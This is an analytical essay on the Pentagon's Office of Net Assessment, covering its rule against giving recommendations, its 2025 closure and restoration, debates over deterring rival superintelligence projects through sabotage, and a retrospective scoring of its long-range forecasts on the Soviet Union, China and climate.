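MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay progress. Engineers who find a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. Both still made progress, but more slowly.

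A simple calculation shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a state from trying to reach superintelligence first. Let *G* be what the state would gain by succeeding, *C* what it would lose by trying and failing, compared with not trying, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. On average, the state gains by trying if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *C*, which means *q* is less than *G* / (*G* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time.

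Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme a rival destroys. Trying and failing is therefore little worse than not trying, which pushes the figure higher still. But failure could also mean war, which raises *C* enormously, and MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that is favourable on average.

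Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival presses on. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, might choose a less dangerous method, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This makes part of MAIM a cost-imposition strategy, with the same weakness as the American bomber example, because nobody has estimated what either side would spend.

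#### Would it stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney think the threats may not be believable. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks, so a Chinese leader ordering a major cyberattack on American data centres would have to consider the risk of nuclear war, and might prefer the risk of American dominance. They add that governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

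Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and they regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act. They may be right that attitudes will change, but this would have to happen in both capitals at roughly the same time. Otherwise, a state that saw sabotage as self-defence would be dealing with one that still saw it as an act of war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security at AI companies could make deterrence dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents missile strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If companies learned to resist both, missile strikes would be the only option left. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to protect their AI projects so heavily that they alarm a rival.

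Other RAND researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

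The precision-weapons case supports Frelinger and Mueller on this point. The Russian army could disperse its ammunition depots in Ukraine without reading Ukrainian intentions or agreeing on a red line. American companies could similarly store copies of their models in several places and keep spare chips and electrical transformers. But dispersal protects a country only against an attack on its own laboratories, not against a reckless project in a rival's. MAIM at least offers an answer to such a project, though it depends on detecting the project in time.

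## Keeping diagnosis apart from recommendation

Most of the papers on sabotage, resilience and restraint in AI both diagnose the competition and prescribe a policy, so a reader can't easily tell whether the policy came from the evidence or guided the search for it. Marshall tried to avoid this problem by leaving recommendations out. His memorandum on the nature of net assessment excluded advice about the size and structure of the armed forces.

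### Why leave advice out

If an assessor reports that aircraft carriers are becoming easier to find, the navy may dislike the finding but can accept it. If the assessor also recommends buying fewer carriers, the navy has billions of dollars at stake and will look for every flaw in the work. The secretary of defense then hears an argument about how many carriers to buy and may learn little about the missiles that threaten them.

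Giving advice can also bias the analyst's judgment. Someone who has argued for a weapon has a motive to see the threat it is meant to counter as serious, because evidence that the threat is shrinking is also evidence that the advice was wrong.

The most practical reason to keep diagnosis apart from recommendation is access to data. The armed services keep the records of their own failings, and they will probably refuse the next request from an office that used those records against their programmes. The Competitive Strategies Initiative is a rough example. It lost the right to assess secret weapons programmes after its proposals threatened existing budgets. Marshall's office stayed out of such fights and lasted decades longer, though it was also older and had more supporters.

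The rule leaves the decision with the official responsible for it, who has to weigh money, allies and Congress as well as the military balance. According to Krepinevich's article *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (CNAS, 2025), Marshall's motto for his staff was "We're here to inform, not to please".

But a diagnosis often implies a policy. An assessment that American bombers make Moscow spend heavily on air defence favours bombers, even if it doesn't recommend them. The choice of subject also implies advice. An assessor who studies a rival's missiles for ten years and never studies accidental war is in effect telling the secretary to worry more about the missiles.

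### How the office protected its independence

Most Pentagon papers pass through many offices on their way to the secretary, and officials in each can object or soften the wording. Marshall's staff reported directly to the secretary, so nobody in between could block or weaken their findings. The drawback was that a secretary with other interests could ignore them.

The office also had unusual freedom to choose its questions. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) describes how it commissioned research in later years. The Pentagon's contracting office invited researchers to propose their own projects on subjects such as future naval warfare, space, war games and machine intelligence, and kept the invitation open for five years. Two or three advisers from the Office of Net Assessment judged each proposal.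 A winning proposal became the basis of the contract, whereas the department writes the task for most contracts. Between October 2015 and December 2020 this process led to 88 contracts worth $27.1 million in total, or about $300,000 each. It brought in questions that a dozen officials might never have thought of, though outsiders had a financial interest in the subjects they proposed.

Marshall liked to compare rival studies. While the CIA was estimating the Soviet defence burden, for example, his office paid RAND economists to estimate what Moscow spent supporting its allies and clients abroad, which the CIA's defence figures mostly left out. Such competition helps only if the researchers start from different assumptions, and that depended partly on Marshall, who chose them.

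People who had worked for Marshall rose to senior posts. James Roche became secretary of the Air Force in 2001, and Eliot Cohen became counselor of the State Department in 2007. Others went to think tanks and universities. They were free to recommend policies and could defend his office. When Defense Secretary William Cohen planned to move it out of the Pentagon in 1997, Marshall's admirers objected and it stayed.

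### Air-Sea Battle

The office's neutrality is hardest to defend in the case of Air-Sea Battle, a plan for fighting a country that could keep American forces at a distance with precision weapons. Marshall's office had spent years studying China's growing ability to do this. In 2009 Robert Gates, by then defense secretary, told the navy and air force to develop a joint concept for dealing with the problem. In May 2010 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank that Krepinevich led and Marshall's office helped to fund, published its own detailed version. Its lead author, Jan van Tol, had served in Marshall's office.

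In that version, American and allied forces would survive China's opening missile strikes, blind its satellites and radars, and attack its missile launchers, including those on the mainland. They would then blockade China from a distance. The paper recommended what to buy for such a war, including more long-range weapons and stronger defences for bases. The Pentagon opened an Air-Sea Battle office in 2011, although officials said the concept was not aimed at any particular country.

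Opponents criticized the plan as expensive and dangerous. An internal assessment for the head of the Marine Corps, reported by The Washington Post in 2012, called a navy and air force built for Air-Sea Battle "preposterously expensive". The marines had their own budget to protect, but the risk that strikes on the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war was serious. That year T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposed an alternative called Offshore Control. He accepted that China's missiles made nearby bases dangerous, but wanted to cut off China's seaborne trade from afar without striking its territory.

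Hammes's plan is good evidence for Marshall's rule because it shows that two strategists can share a diagnosis and prescribe very different things. But the history of AirSea Battle weakens the office's claim to neutrality. Its assessments could stay free of advice while its money and former staff helped one strategy reach the public first. The navy and air force also had their own reasons to welcome a plan that needed ships and aircraft after years of land wars. The Pentagon dropped the name AirSea Battle in 2015.

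### Complaints about contracts

In January 2019 Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether the Office of Net Assessment had used contracts for partisan politics or other improper or wasteful work. His request led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Research Project on DoD Office of Net Assessment Contract Management* (2019). It concerned Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an FBI informant on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Halper had failed to document his research for four studies worth $1 million. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained about its contracting. The office later accused him of mishandling sensitive data, and by August 2019 he was suspended without pay.

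The inspector general found incomplete contract files, too few checks that contractors had done the agreed work, and incomplete travel records. These findings show poor supervision but are not evidence of partisan work. In a December letter to the acting inspector general, Grassley (2020) complained that the office had still not fully answered his questions about Halper.

The 2022 audit looked beyond Halper to 23 of the office's 92 recent contracts, picked at random, and found faults in every one. The auditors concluded that officials had wrongly approved $9.8 million of invoices. That figure doesn't measure money lost, since about $9.1 million of it was counted because the people who approved the invoices lacked the formal authority to do so. The auditors also found that, on two service contracts worth $4.1 million, the office had no documented way of checking that it had received what it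 paid for.

The auditors also blamed the Pentagon's contracting office. It had appointed the required supervisor late on all 23 contracts, and its staff had stopped attending regular meetings with Marshall's old office. One employee there was responsible for overseeing all the research contracts. The office's records improved after it adopted new rules in 2019, but they still lacked some correspondence with contractors, partly because researchers often talked directly to the research director. These conversations probably helped the research, but they left auditors with few records to examine.

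The audit shows careless administration, but it did not assess the quality of the studies, which matters more. In February 2025 Grassley reasonably asked Hegseth how many net assessments the office had produced since 2007. Outsiders can't answer that question because the assessments are secret. Secrecy let the office speak frankly to the secretary, but it also made the office hard to defend in public.

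### Closed in March, restored in October

Breaking Defense obtained the order that Hegseth signed on 13 March 2025 and reported it in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. The order moved the office's civilian staff to other jobs in the department, sent its officers back to their services and ended all its contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, quoted the Pentagon's spokesman using a similar phrase, "in alignment with the department’s strategic priorities".

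An office meant to tell the secretary when his priorities are mistaken can't do that well if it has to conform to them. A secretary is still entitled to decide what advice he needs, and Ashton Carter had already tried to shift the office towards nearer threats when he chose Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall in 2015.

Grassley thanked God for the closure of the Pentagon office, which he said would save more than $20 million a year, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The New York Times put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million, in a report quoted by Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. Even $20 million is about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget, so the saving can't have been the main reason.

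The office's defenders argued that nobody else would do its work. Krepinevich, who had ties to the office and was hardly neutral, credited it with seeing in the 1990s that China would become a military rival, when most people in Washington expected otherwise. The Hill's opinion piece *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) called the closure an act of self-harm driven by a vendetta. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and make miscalculation more likely. It also suggested that the closure could significantly change the military balance, which seems too strong because intelligence agencies and universities went on studying China. The better argument is that none of them had the job of comparing China with the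 United States over decades and reporting the result directly to the secretary.

The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, with a smaller budget. As of late 2026 there seems to be no public account of who directs the office, what its whole budget is or whether its head still reports directly to the secretary. HigherGov's database entry *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* lists $2.9 million for one research line in 2025 and a request for $3.5 million in 2026. The Pentagon released that request in June 2025, while the office was officially closed, so either officials already expected to revive the work or nobody had updated the budget. The entry also includes "recommending strategies" among the office's tasks, which, if accurate, means the rule against recommendations had already weakened.

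### Who could assess the AI competition now?

An American assessor needs honest information about American weaknesses, and the Pentagon now publishes less of it. According to government auditors cited in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Hegseth ordered the office that independently tests new weapons cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, though it was back to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office then took its public reports off the internet because, a defence official said, foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of American vulnerabilities. That danger is real, but American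 researchers outside the government have lost the same evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July on staff cuts at the office of the director of national intelligence, where the official overseeing a council of analysts was on administrative leave.

*'Best Minds'?*, a critical report from the left-wing outlet Common Dreams, describes Project Meridian, a 120-day study to forecast the future of war that Hegseth announced in autumn 2026. Its leaders are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey know a great deal about the technology, but they also sell it to the Pentagon, so a finding that autonomous weapons will decide future wars would be good for their business.

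The same difficulty affects any diagnosis of the AI competition, because the people who know most have the most to gain or lose.

| Who | What they can see | What they mostly can't see | Their interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own unreleased models, methods and compute | Rival laboratories | Investment, sales and regulation |
| Chip designers | Orders and customers | How customers use the chips | Export rules |
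| US intelligence agencies | Secret information about China | Much of what happens inside American companies | The approval of the officials they serve |
| The US Commerce Department | Export licences and tests of some models | Military use | It promotes American industry and enforces the controls |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Some American models before release | Chinese laboratories' private work | It needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access |
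| Think tanks and research institutes | Public data and their own tests | Unpublished models and secret programmes | Grants, some from people or firms with a stake in AI |

Even good work can become slanted. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It was one of the closest things to a public net comparison by the government, and it found the American models better on most tests and much harder to hijack. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department was also responsible for the chip controls, presented it as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. Research institutes have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that Epoch AI developed, and had access to most of its problems.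 Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

An impartial assessor would need the legal power to obtain companies' data. The Pentagon's directive on net assessment doesn't give that power because it covers only the department. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Voluntary access is a partial substitute. METR learned far more inside Anthropic than it could have from outside, but Anthropic decided what the public could read.

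Marshall's rival studies suggest a cheaper improvement. Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite things from the chip controls, so an assessor could ask both for estimates of Chinese computing power and the assumptions behind them. An estimate they agree on is fairly credible, since one of them would prefer a different answer. If they disagree, the assessor can compare their assumptions to see which one to investigate. The method doesn't help with questions on which all American companies have the same interest, such as whether AI will be important enough to justify government support.

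No existing body combines access to the laboratories, secret information about China and independence from the policies it would study. A small government office with no role in export controls or procurement would probably come closest, if it could send evaluators into the companies. It would still depend on a president or secretary who wanted to hear unwelcome findings.

### When a decision can't wait

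Some of the office's classified assessments took several years, according to the inspector general. A government deciding whether to license a new chip may have only weeks, and the models the chip would run could be obsolete before a careful study was finished.

Speed is therefore the best argument for letting analysts make recommendations. Few people understand both the technology and China, and a secretary with little time may need them to say which choices are still open. Companies and lobbyists will offer advice even if analysts don't, and an official who receives a careful diagnosis from analysts and a finished plan from a lobbyist may take the plan.

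The reasons for keeping diagnosis apart from recommendation are just as good when time is short. Analysts under pressure have less chance to notice that they are favouring evidence for their own proposal. Policy also changes quickly. In 2025 the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed itself a few months later. An assessor who had campaigned for the ban would then have had trouble getting policymakers to listen, but a sound estimate of how much the chip added to China's computing power would have been useful throughout.

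The Cuban missile crisis shows that separating diagnosis from recommendation needn't take years. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October 1962, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the evidence on the 16th. His advisers then argued for days over an air strike or a blockade while the photographic analysts kept reporting how soon the missiles would be ready. The separation wasn't complete, since the director of the CIA joined that argument. AI is much harder to assess than the missile sites were, because aerial photographs can't reveal a better training method.

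For AI, an assessor could write conditional findings. A paper on renting chips abroad might estimate how many months a limit on rentals would delay Chinese companies if regulators can identify linked data centres, and how many if they can't. It would also give the likely cost to American firms in each case, and leave the choice to the responsible officials. The assessor should date and file the estimates before anyone proposes a policy, and other people should write the policy options. The assessor still influences the outcome by deciding which conditions to examine, but others can check the estimates and ask for more.

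Marshall's rule suits questions about where a rivalry is heading, but it shouldn't stop an analyst from raising an alarm. An analyst who discovers that thieves are copying a laboratory's most capable model should tell the laboratory to disconnect the model at once, and can write the assessment afterwards.

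## How the office's long-range judgments turned out

An office that leaves decisions to other people has to be judged by its diagnoses, and many of those that Marshall's office made are now old enough to check. Four questions, fixed in advance, make it harder to bend the standard to suit a favourite case:

- Was the claim specific, and did it have a date?
- What did official opinion say at the time? A correct forecast that everyone shared is no sign of special skill.
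- What happened?
- Did anyone act on it?

A long-range judgment's usefulness can conflict with its accuracy. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the danger, the warning looks wrong afterwards. An article from the Naval Submarine League lists such "feedback effects" among the reasons to be cautious about studies of the future.

A forecast states what will probably happen, while a scenario describes something that could happen so that planners can think about their response. It is therefore unfair to call a scenario wrong because its events didn't occur, or to credit its author because a few did.

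### Why the record is hard to read

Most of the assessments are still secret. A newspaper column of April 2001, excerpted in SourceWatch's *Andrew Marshall*, advised anyone curious about Marshall's views to read his former staff instead. Two of them, Krepinevich and Watts, wrote the best-known book on his career, *The Last Warrior* (2015). They know far more about the assessments than any outsider, but readers can't check what they left out.

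People also remember successes better than failures, because few people write about studies of problems that never arose. Suppose an office with no special skill makes 40 bold long-range judgments, each with a one in four chance of being right. About ten will come true by luck, and a book about only those ten would make the office look skilled. A reader needs to see the other 30 as well to tell luck from skill.

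It is often unclear whose judgment a document contains. Every summer for years, Marshall gathered experts at the Naval War College in Rhode Island to study a question for the Pentagon. He directed the 1997 study with James Roche, another former member of his staff, but the U.S. Department of Defense (1997) noted in the preface that the contents were not official policy. Contractors' work is even harder to attribute. In 2015 USA Today revealed that a researcher paid by the office had studied video of Vladimir Putin's movements and suggested that Putin had a form of autism. The Pentagon said the report had never reached the secretary of defense. It would be unreasonable to treat that suggestion as the office's view, and for the same reason a contractor's good forecast shouldn't count as the office's success.

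### The scores

The table includes work that Marshall's office wrote, commissioned or influenced.

| Judgment | Kind | Specific and dated? | Ahead of official opinion? | Did it come true? | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence took 10 to 20 percent of GNP (1975) | Estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the CIA's later figures | The CIA raised its estimate, using its own new information |
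| The Soviet Union was weaker than it looked (1980s) | Diagnosis | No | Partly | Yes | Hard to trace |
| Precision weapons would transform war (1992) | Forecast | Loosely | Yes, in the United States | Partly, and slowly | Yes, in part |
| China would be the next major rival (1990s) | Forecast | No | By some years | Yes | Slowly |
| Output and military spending in 15 countries to 2010 (RAND, 1989) | Forecast | Yes | Partly | The direction did, most of the figures didn't | Hard to trace |
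| No foreseeable conflict in Europe would threaten vital American interests ("Asia 2025", 1999) | Forecast | Loosely | No | No | The United States went on reducing its forces there |
| Pakistan collapses, or China and India divide Asia ("Asia 2025", 1999) | Scenarios | Yes | Not applicable | Not scored | Perhaps, on policy towards India |
| Ocean currents fail and Europe freezes (2003) | Scenario | Yes | Not applicable | Not scored | Hard to trace |

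Marshall's estimate of the Soviet military burden is the clearest success. The CIA's 1976 revision fell within his range, largely for a reason he had suggested beforehand. But the estimate was a judgment about the present, so it doesn't show that he could forecast twenty years ahead.

His studies of Soviet weakness in the 1980s were right too, but less original. The CIA had been reporting slower Soviet growth since the 1970s. In 1976 the French historian Emmanuel Todd had predicted, based partly on rising infant mortality, that the Soviet system would collapse. No public document shows Marshall forecasting a break-up. The economic projections prepared for his working group in the late 1980s assumed that the Soviet Union would still exist in 2010.

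### The projections to 2010

In 1986 the Reagan administration set up the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy to propose a defence strategy for the next two decades. Its main report, *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), lists Marshall and the RAND economist Charles Wolf among the chairmen of its working groups. The two led the group on the future security environment, which published its own paper, *Sources of change in the future security environment* (1988). Wolf's team at RAND supplied the group with figures for 15 countries. The undersecretary of defense for policy paid for that work, so it was not strictly a product of Marshall's office, but it is easier to check than anything else he had a hand in.

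*Long-Term Economic and Military Trends, 1950-2010* (Wolf, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 1989) calculated each country's output from its labour, its capital (such as machines and buildings) and its productivity. In the usual version of such a model, growth in output is the growth of productivity plus a weighted average of the growth of labour and capital. If labour grows by 1 percent a year and capital by 6, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, together they add 3 percentage points to output growth. Output then grows by 5 percent a year if productivity grows by 2 percent, and by 9 percent if productivity grows by 6. Nobody can measure future productivity, so the forecast depends heavily on the economist's judgment of it.

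The table compares their projections with their estimates of growth in the 1980s and with the growth that followed. The last column is rounded from official statistics.

| Country | Growth a year, 1980–90 (percent) | Projected for 1990–2010 | Actual, 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Taiwan | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| South Korea | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| India | 3.9 | 4.1 | 6 |
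| France | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1 |
| China | 6.7 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Soviet Union | 0.8 | 1.6 | Below 0.5 (Russia alone) |

The American figure was almost exactly right and the Taiwanese one was close. The two that mattered most to American strategy in Asia were badly wrong, too low for China and too high for Japan. Wolf and colleagues expected China's economy to grow two and a half times between 1990 and 2010, and it grew about sevenfold. They expected Japan's output per person to match or pass America's, but in 2010 it was about three-quarters of the American level after adjusting for prices. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Power Center Shifts Toward Pacific Rim, Study Says* gave prominence to Japan's predicted lead in 1989, soon before Japanese property and share prices began to collapse. The geographer Vaclav Smil, in *Japan and China*,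 warns that many national trends become visible only when they have reached breaking point.

The much simpler method of assuming that each country would keep growing as it had in the 1980s would have done about as well as the RAND team, and would have come closer for five of the nine countries in the table, including China. The team had looked at China's record and plans and judged that its growth would slow. The Chinese government expected growth of 6 to 7 percent a year for the rest of the century, which was also closer to the truth than the team's forecast.

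The economists did improve on common opinion on one point, the size of China's economy. They converted Chinese output into dollars using purchasing-power parity, a rate based on what money buys in each country, and got about $1.2 trillion for 1986, much more than most published estimates. To check this, they reasoned that most of China's output went to keeping its people at or above subsistence, which cost nearly $1,000 a head at American prices. Multiplying that by more than a billion people gave nearly the same total.

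The choice of exchange rate also affects how accurate a forecast appears. Wolf and colleagues projected that China's economy in 2010 would be slightly larger than Japan's and second only to America's. This matches the outcome at market exchange rates, at which China overtook Japan that year. But the team used purchasing-power parity, and by that measure China's economy was already more than twice as large as Japan's.

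A more serious fault in the Soviet projections was that they all assumed the country would stay together. It broke up less than three years after the note appeared. Because the effect of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms was so uncertain, the team produced several versions, with Soviet output in 2010 ranging from $2.1 trillion to $4.7 trillion in 1986 prices. Even the worst case, labelled "perestroika fails", had the economy growing by about 1.4 percent a year.

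The military projections repeated these errors and added others. They put American spending in 2010 anywhere from less than half the Soviet level to a third above it, depending on which American and Soviet cases are compared. Actual American spending was many times Russia's. China's military spending was projected to reach about half of America's as the armed forces' share of output rose towards 6 percent. By most outside estimates the share was about 2 percent, so military spending stayed well below half the American level even though the economy grew much faster than projected.

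The team expected Egypt's economy to grow by less than 2 percent a year and unemployment to exceed 40 percent, which might threaten political stability. Growth was more than twice as fast, and official unemployment in 2010 was about 9 percent. A popular uprising overthrew the government in early 2011, so the forecast could be counted as a success, although the reasoning behind it was wrong.

Wolf and colleagues warned against attributing a high degree of accuracy to their estimates. They were right in their main conclusion that economic and military power would keep shifting towards the Pacific, and in their view that the orientation of China and Japan would matter as much to Washington as Soviet hostility. They predicted the direction of the trend far more accurately than the numbers, at least for the three countries that mattered most.

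### China, and "Asia 2025"

Defenders of the office now cite its judgment on China most often. CNAS says that in the 1990s the office's analysts studied the Chinese leadership and concluded that China meant to build the capabilities needed to overturn the American-led order. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships, along with missiles designed to keep American forces at a distance. Experts still disagree about whether China's leaders want to overturn the whole order or only American dominance in Asia.

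The office was early, though not alone, in seeing China as a rival. The National Defense University, the Pentagon's own college, was optimistic about the world in 1995, but its *Strategic Assessment 1999* (Binnendijk and Kugler 1999) reported that American relations with China had declined significantly. The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century (1999), an official body looking ahead to 2025, thought China might become a nationalist state run by linked political, military and business elites. Outside government, two American journalists had published a widely read book, *The Coming Conflict with China*, in 1997. The office's lead over official opinion was therefore perhaps five years rather than the several decades its admirers suggest, although no national security strategy plainly called China a rival until 2017.

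The fullest public statement of the view was the U.S. Department of Defense's *Asia 2025* (1999), a summer study held at the Naval War College from 25 July to 4 August 1999. A French defence library's catalogue lists it as a study for the undersecretary for policy, but writers often credit it to Marshall's office because he ran the series. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Weekly FLASH Update 21 March, 2000* (2000), the study predicted that "China will be a persistent competitor of the United States". It argued that a strong China would keep challenging the status quo, and that a weak one might turn to military adventures to shore up its leaders.

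That prediction has come true, but it was a safe one, because it would have held whether China was rich or poor. It would have been wrong only if China had accepted American alliances in Asia. The participants also said little about what form the rivalry would take, and a prediction about that would have been a better test.

The rest of the study consisted of scenarios, which the Indian magazine Outlook quoted at length in Harish Mehta's article *To Play The Nukebox Tune*. In one, Pakistan falls apart, India tries and fails to destroy its nuclear weapons in 2012, Pakistan uses some of them against Indian troops, and American B-2 bombers destroy the rest. By 2020 Pakistan has disappeared into an Indian confederation. In another, India tests nuclear weapons again in 2008 and later joins China in pushing the US Navy out of the region. In a third, American forces leave Japan and South Korea by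 2015, and China and the United States then fight a naval battle in which the United States loses lives and aircraft.

None of this happened. Indian and Chinese troops killed one another on their border in 2020, and India has moved closer to the United States. But the participants had cautioned that the scenarios were not predictive and called them "highly imaginative descriptions". Ashley Tellis of RAND, who took part, told Outlook that such studies help policymakers think about futures they would otherwise be too busy to consider.

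One scenario had China establishing naval bases in the South China Sea between 2000 and 2015 while the countries of South-East Asia failed to act together. China did build artificial islands there from late 2013, with runways and later missiles, and its neighbours never agreed on a common response. This deserves little credit as foresight, because the scenarios contained dozens of dated events, and a reader who excuses the wrong dates can't count the lucky ones as successes.

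The study may have been more useful than accurate. It suggested that Washington might have to relax its strict policy against the spread of nuclear weapons to win India over. The United States did so in an agreement with India that took effect in 2008, which Tellis helped to negotiate. Many people in Washington wanted better relations with India, so the study cannot be said to have caused the agreement, but Tellis plausibly brought ideas from his work on the study into the negotiations.

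Its effect on planning for China is harder to separate from a shift toward Asia that was already under way. In 2000, Ricks reported in *The Target is China* that Defense Secretary William Cohen had recently read "Asia 2025". By then the navy, which had based 60 percent of its attack submarines in the Atlantic, had split them evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. One official estimated that about two-thirds of the Pentagon's forward-looking war games over the previous eight years had been set at least partly in Asia. Even so, the Joint Chiefs removed China's name from their main planning document and warned of an unnamed "peer competitor" instead.

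A forecast of rivalry can also help cause it. Ricks reported that some specialists were reminding Washington of Britain's mistakes with Germany before 1914. Chinese generals could read about American war games in the newspapers, and American preparations gave them a reason to prepare too. It is therefore hard to say how much the office's correct judgment about China came from insight into Chinese aims. But China had its own motives, including Taiwan, and would probably have built a large modern navy whatever Marshall's office wrote.

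### The climate scenario

In 2003 Marshall sponsored a study of sudden climate change, for which the Pentagon hired Peter Schwartz, president of the scenario-planning company Global Business Network (WBUR, *Abrupt Climate Change*, 2004). In *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario* (2003), Schwartz and Randall imagined what would happen if the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north failed. They based the scenario on a cooling about 8,200 years ago, when temperatures in Greenland fell by roughly 5 degrees Fahrenheit.

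"An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security," a 2003 report written for the office, describes a future in which storms make The Hague uninhabitable in 2007 and the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe begin to collapse in 2010. Over the next ten years northern Europe cools by up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit, and its climate becomes more like Siberia's. Russia joins the European Union in 2018, and French and German forces skirmish over the Rhine in 2022. By 2025 the Union is near collapse and China is in civil war. Europe has instead grown warmer, and the currents still flow, though scientists disagree about how much they are weakening.

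Schwartz and Randall wrote that the scenario was plausible but "not the most likely", and that the climate scientists they had consulted considered it extreme. Many newspapers treated it as a forecast anyway. According to a web notice from the time, also headed *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario* (2004), some press stories described the scenario as a classified projection that Britain would soon have a Siberian climate, and Pentagon officials replied that such events were extremely unlikely.

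The paper can still be judged on its advice, although Marshall's rule would have kept advice out of an assessment. Schwartz and Randall recommended better climate models, measures of which countries were most vulnerable, and rehearsals of the response. They argued that the risk, "although uncertain and quite possibly small", should become a national security concern. That argument doesn't depend on the scenario coming true. By 2010 the Pentagon's main strategy review discussed climate change, but mostly gradual warming, and other groups had been pressing the same point.

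Schwartz and Randall chose precise dates to make the danger vivid, but the dates also made the paper easy to mistake for a prediction. Marshall seems to have preferred less vivid scenarios. James Der Derian, a scholar who attended one of his seminars on future war, recalled that Marshall's only comment after two days was that it would be better to err on the side of being unimaginative.

### What the office is said to have missed

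One judgment in "Asia 2025" has aged very badly. The study objected that most American forces were in Europe, "where there are no foreseeable conflicts threatening vital U.S. interests". Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Some Americans would deny that vital interests are at stake, but their government has spent tens of billions of dollars on the war. Most officials in 1999 would have agreed with the study, but that does not excuse an office that prided itself on questioning conventional wisdom.

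Terrorism is the omission critics mention most. In the first half of 2001, Marshall was leading a review of American strategy for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The Christian Science Monitor's *US military tries to plan for rise of Asia* described the review in terms of China, India and control of the sea. SourceWatch questions what his office was thinking about in the eight months before the attacks of 11 September. An official commission had warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. No public evidence shows that Marshall's office gave a similar warning, though a secret one could exist. Tracking terrorist groups was also the job of other agencies.

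The long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raise a better objection. Over twenty years the United States lost thousands of lives and spent trillions of dollars on them, while China modernised its forces. An assessor of the balance with China needed to ask how likely the United States was to exhaust itself elsewhere, as it had in Vietnam, because this is a lasting American habit and it affects the balance greatly. Marshall's defenders can say that he was responsible for long competitions between major powers and that a dozen people can't study everything, but these wars affected the competition with China.

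The neglect was not total. Krepinevich, who had written a critical history of the US Army in Vietnam, proposed a strategy for fighting the insurgents in Iraq in 2005, though by then he was working outside government. "Asia 2025" had pointed out that about 85 percent of American officers studying a foreign language were learning a European one. A few years later, commanders needed speakers of Arabic and Pashto.

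### Method, judgment or memory?

*The Last Warrior* presents Marshall as repeatedly early on the burden of Soviet defence, precision weapons and Asia. A 2019 tribute in Foreign Affairs placed him among the most consistent and perceptive contributors to American strategy since the Second World War. The journalists Ken Silverstein and Jason Vest wrote sceptical profiles around 2000, and The National Interest later published an attack on him. Silverstein called him one of the military's most effective "pork-seeking missiles", which even Vest thought might be an overstatement because Marshall wanted to cancel so many weapons.

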